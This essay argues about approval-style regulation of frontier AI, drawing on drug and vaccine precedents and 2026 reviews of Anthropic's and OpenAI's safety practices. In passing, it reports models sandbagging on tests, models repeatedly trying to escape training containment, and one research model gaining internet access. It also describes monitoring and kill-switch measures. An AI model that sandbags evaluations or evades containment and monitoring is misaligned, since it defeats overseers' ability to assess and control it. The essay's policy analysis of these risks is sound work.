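Unlike a drug that is shelved after failing its trials, an AI model can be dangerous without being released, because thieves can copy its weights and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Approval might therefore have to cover large training runs too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would let the US government block both commercial releases and a company's internal training or use of a model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s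 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports this power but expects disputes over decisions because methods for assessing AI risk are still so undeveloped.

Enforcement would take many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable group watches AI developers. Large training runs are hard to hide from the owners of the data centers that host them, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. Such a move matters more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model can harm people far from where it was built. Not every country would necessarily lower its standards to attract developers. Europe, for example, used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States and later moved toward the American approach.

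Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but that governments could develop them. US drug regulation grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market only after they had gone on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators' tests improved along with pharmacology and statistics. Governments could similarly begin with registration and incident reports for AI, and add approval where good tests exist.

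Attempts to break into test networks are a plausible place to start. They measure a proxy for the real danger, but drug regulators often rely on proxies too. For example, they may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The weakness of building a system gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that people might not be able to recover from the first severe failure.

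### The cost of reviewing every model

An approval system for AI could repeat the errors that Chappell and others saw in the pandemic, by holding back products that would do more good than harm. The delay might not reduce the risk much. If a regulator controlled only public release, a company could keep using an unapproved model for its own research during the review, so any danger from that use would remain while the public waited for the benefits.

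A product could also be out of date before a long review ends. Suppose companies submit 20 models a year and each review takes four months, for a total delay of 80 months. If the regulator instead gives every model a one-week test and fully reviews only the three that show dangerous abilities, the total is about 17 months (20 × ¼ + 3 × 4).

This saving depends on the short test catching the dangerous models. A model that detects the test and performs below its ability would pass, so a regulator would also need to check the developer's training records and the model's behavior in ordinary use.

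### Permission that lapses

Emergency authorization is more flexible than full approval, but it only partly suits AI. It required that people have no adequate, approved alternative. A new AI model usually has an alternative in the model it replaces, so its benefit is only the improvement over that model. There is also usually no emergency. These differences weaken the case for accepting thin data about AI, though the conditions attached to the authorizations are still worth copying.

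A regulator could allow a hosted model for six months, require the developer to report serious incidents, and publish in advance a list of findings that would end the permission. The permission should lapse automatically if the developer does not supply the data. Drug companies often leave promised studies unfinished once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 five years later.

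Staged release limits the harm done while evidence comes in. Suppose a new model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 each week, and the developer notices the problem after 20 reports and needs another week to confirm the cause and switch the model off.

| Users at first | Time until 20 reports | People harmed before the model is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 weeks | 30 |
| 100 million | 20 minutes | about 10,000 |

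The smaller release makes everyone else wait three weeks and spares nearly 10,000 people. But if users report only one case in ten, the first group needs 20 weeks to produce 20 reports, so a stage can be too small to provide much information.

The calculation applies to harms that affect users separately. For shared flaws, adding more of the same kind of user reveals little, so each stage should add new kinds of use. Criminals may also need only one account to misuse a model. Developers can respond by giving a model with strong hacking abilities first to organizations that defend networks, so that they can repair weaknesses before wider release. These measures no longer work once a developer publishes the model's weights.

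### Making evidence arrive sooner

Governments can act on present evidence while they gather more. They can collect reports of harm, pay public institutes to test models before release, and require developers to publish test results. They can also protect outside researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get past a model's refusals, so a researcher who measures how easily criminals could get past them risks losing access or being sued. In 2024, a group of 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for good-faith research of this kind.

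AI incident reports have to be compared with a background rate, as vaccine reports do. Criminals broke into hospital networks before they had AI, so a count of attacks that involved AI doesn't show how many of them AI caused. The relevant measure is how much risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and ordinary software.

AI companies could get a better comparison group than vaccine makers managed to keep. A company could choose at random which users get a new model in March and which get it in June. Suppose each group has a million people and some harm normally affects 1 in 10,000 over those months. If the new model raised the rate by half, the groups would have about 150 and 100 cases, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 time in 500. With groups the size of those in Pfizer's trial, the expected numbers would be about 3 and 2, too close to distinguish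 from chance. This design would miss harm to people who never used the model and harm the company cannot observe, but it is cheap and everyone eventually gets access.

Calls for evidence can also serve as an excuse to delay regulation. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies this way, and fossil fuel companies misled the public despite forecasts of severe harm from climate change in their own reports. The tactic is most effective when the company that benefits from doubt also holds the data. The public will struggle to prove that a model is dangerous if only the developer can see how it behaves inside the company.

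People who ask for more evidence before AI is regulated or released should be willing to say what result would be enough and to support the measures that would produce that evidence. Anyone opposing release whom no test could satisfy is asking for a ban and should defend that position openly.

Neither side currently has an agreed test for the gravest risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intended), but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to verify companies' safety claims when companies have not yet made verifiable ones.

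### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Several decisions in 2026 show how these practices work without a regulator. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

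The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, covered the danger of misaligned models. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also thought, based on examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

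If a model is low-risk only because its abilities are limited, the next model may be riskier. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Passing a safety test is informative only if a dangerous model would have failed it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that 95 percent of safe models and 70 percent of dangerous ones pass a test. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still 7.6 percent. If only 5 percent of dangerous models passed, that chance would fall to about 0.6 percent.

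The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November, but readers saw less of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to keep competitors from using it. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, which helps, but other researchers cannot check its reasoning. The FDA also sees trade secrets, but unlike METR, it can refuse approval.

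In the second November assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's August report lists an update to that threshold among the changes since the previous report. The update may have been justified, since early standards are often badly drawn. But when a company writes the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and can revise it, outsiders have little assurance that any finding would change what the company does. The FDA published its standard for COVID-19 vaccines two months before it had to apply it, and kept to it when the White House objected.

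### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

Last summer, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18) cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI slowed some training and said it would secure its research environments, but a month later a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1.

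The September pause was meant to solve a specific problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually try to break the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new measures, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

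This pause was close to what a useful wait requires. OpenAI had learned of a specific fault, could repair it in days, and could test the repair, with another escape counting against resuming. The delay was also short, at eleven days. But that was too short to find out whether a model would behave well if it did escape, so the pause reduced the risk from one route to harm without settling whether the model was aligned.

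The 35-second limit is also less important than it sounds. The time a model has to do damage is

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

If monitors take six hours to detect a problem, the last term accounts for about 0.2 percent of the total. Faster detection would help far more than a faster switch, and METR found Anthropic's detection weaker than it had appeared.

The public account of the repair comes from OpenAI. The company used its own models to attack the containment, which is a good test only if those models use their full ability. An outside team could repeat the attempt. OpenAI has moved toward giving outsiders something to check. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for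 succeeding at tasks. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation. In November it said it had begun to use them and would review each model before moving it from research to staff use and then to the public. This resembles the phases of a vaccine trial, except that the developer also decides whether its product passes.

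### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay of "at least six weeks." Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

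Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and he proposed a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

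| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The last column is from Gould and Bostock. The results broadly agree, but neither set confirms the other because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates also assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress, and one company's experiment does not guarantee that.

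Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add a delay of 12 weeks, but only if research stopped completely during each one. Gould and Bostock find a shorter delay because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

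Two to three days is a fair measure of the six-week delay if the aim is to slow the whole field. If the aim is to protect one model's weights before the model exists, the relevant measure is how much security Anthropic can add in six weeks. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up," and suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of two or three days contributes almost nothing to that goal.

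The wait was still under way in early December, so nobody could say what Anthropic had learned from it. Aiming for a higher standard gives the wait a better purpose than a date alone would. In January, outsiders will need to know what the security and alignment work had to achieve, whether it succeeded, and whether the company would have waited longer if it had not. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, who could answer those questions. Their answers would be more convincing if Anthropic had told them before the work began what result would count as passing.

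### Pausing alone or together

A company that pauses has to consider what its competitors will do meanwhile, which was a smaller problem for a vaccine regulator. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every US company stopped all frontier research for six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's actual delay uses up only about 1 percent of it. A pause that uses up so little of the lead hardly slows research, so it also gains little time for safety work across the field.

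Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, then seek an international agreement to slow down. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If a few extra months of work were enough, American companies could do it without losing their lead. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than any country's lead would last. Neither estimate is based on a measured rate of progress in safety research, which mattered so much in Bostrom's model.

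Lifland also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that are too capable for their safeguards. Inspectors could measure computing power now, while there is no agreed way to measure whether safeguards are good enough. However, such a limit would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research. It would be easier to justify if it were temporary and came with a published list of the safety results that would allow a government to relax it.
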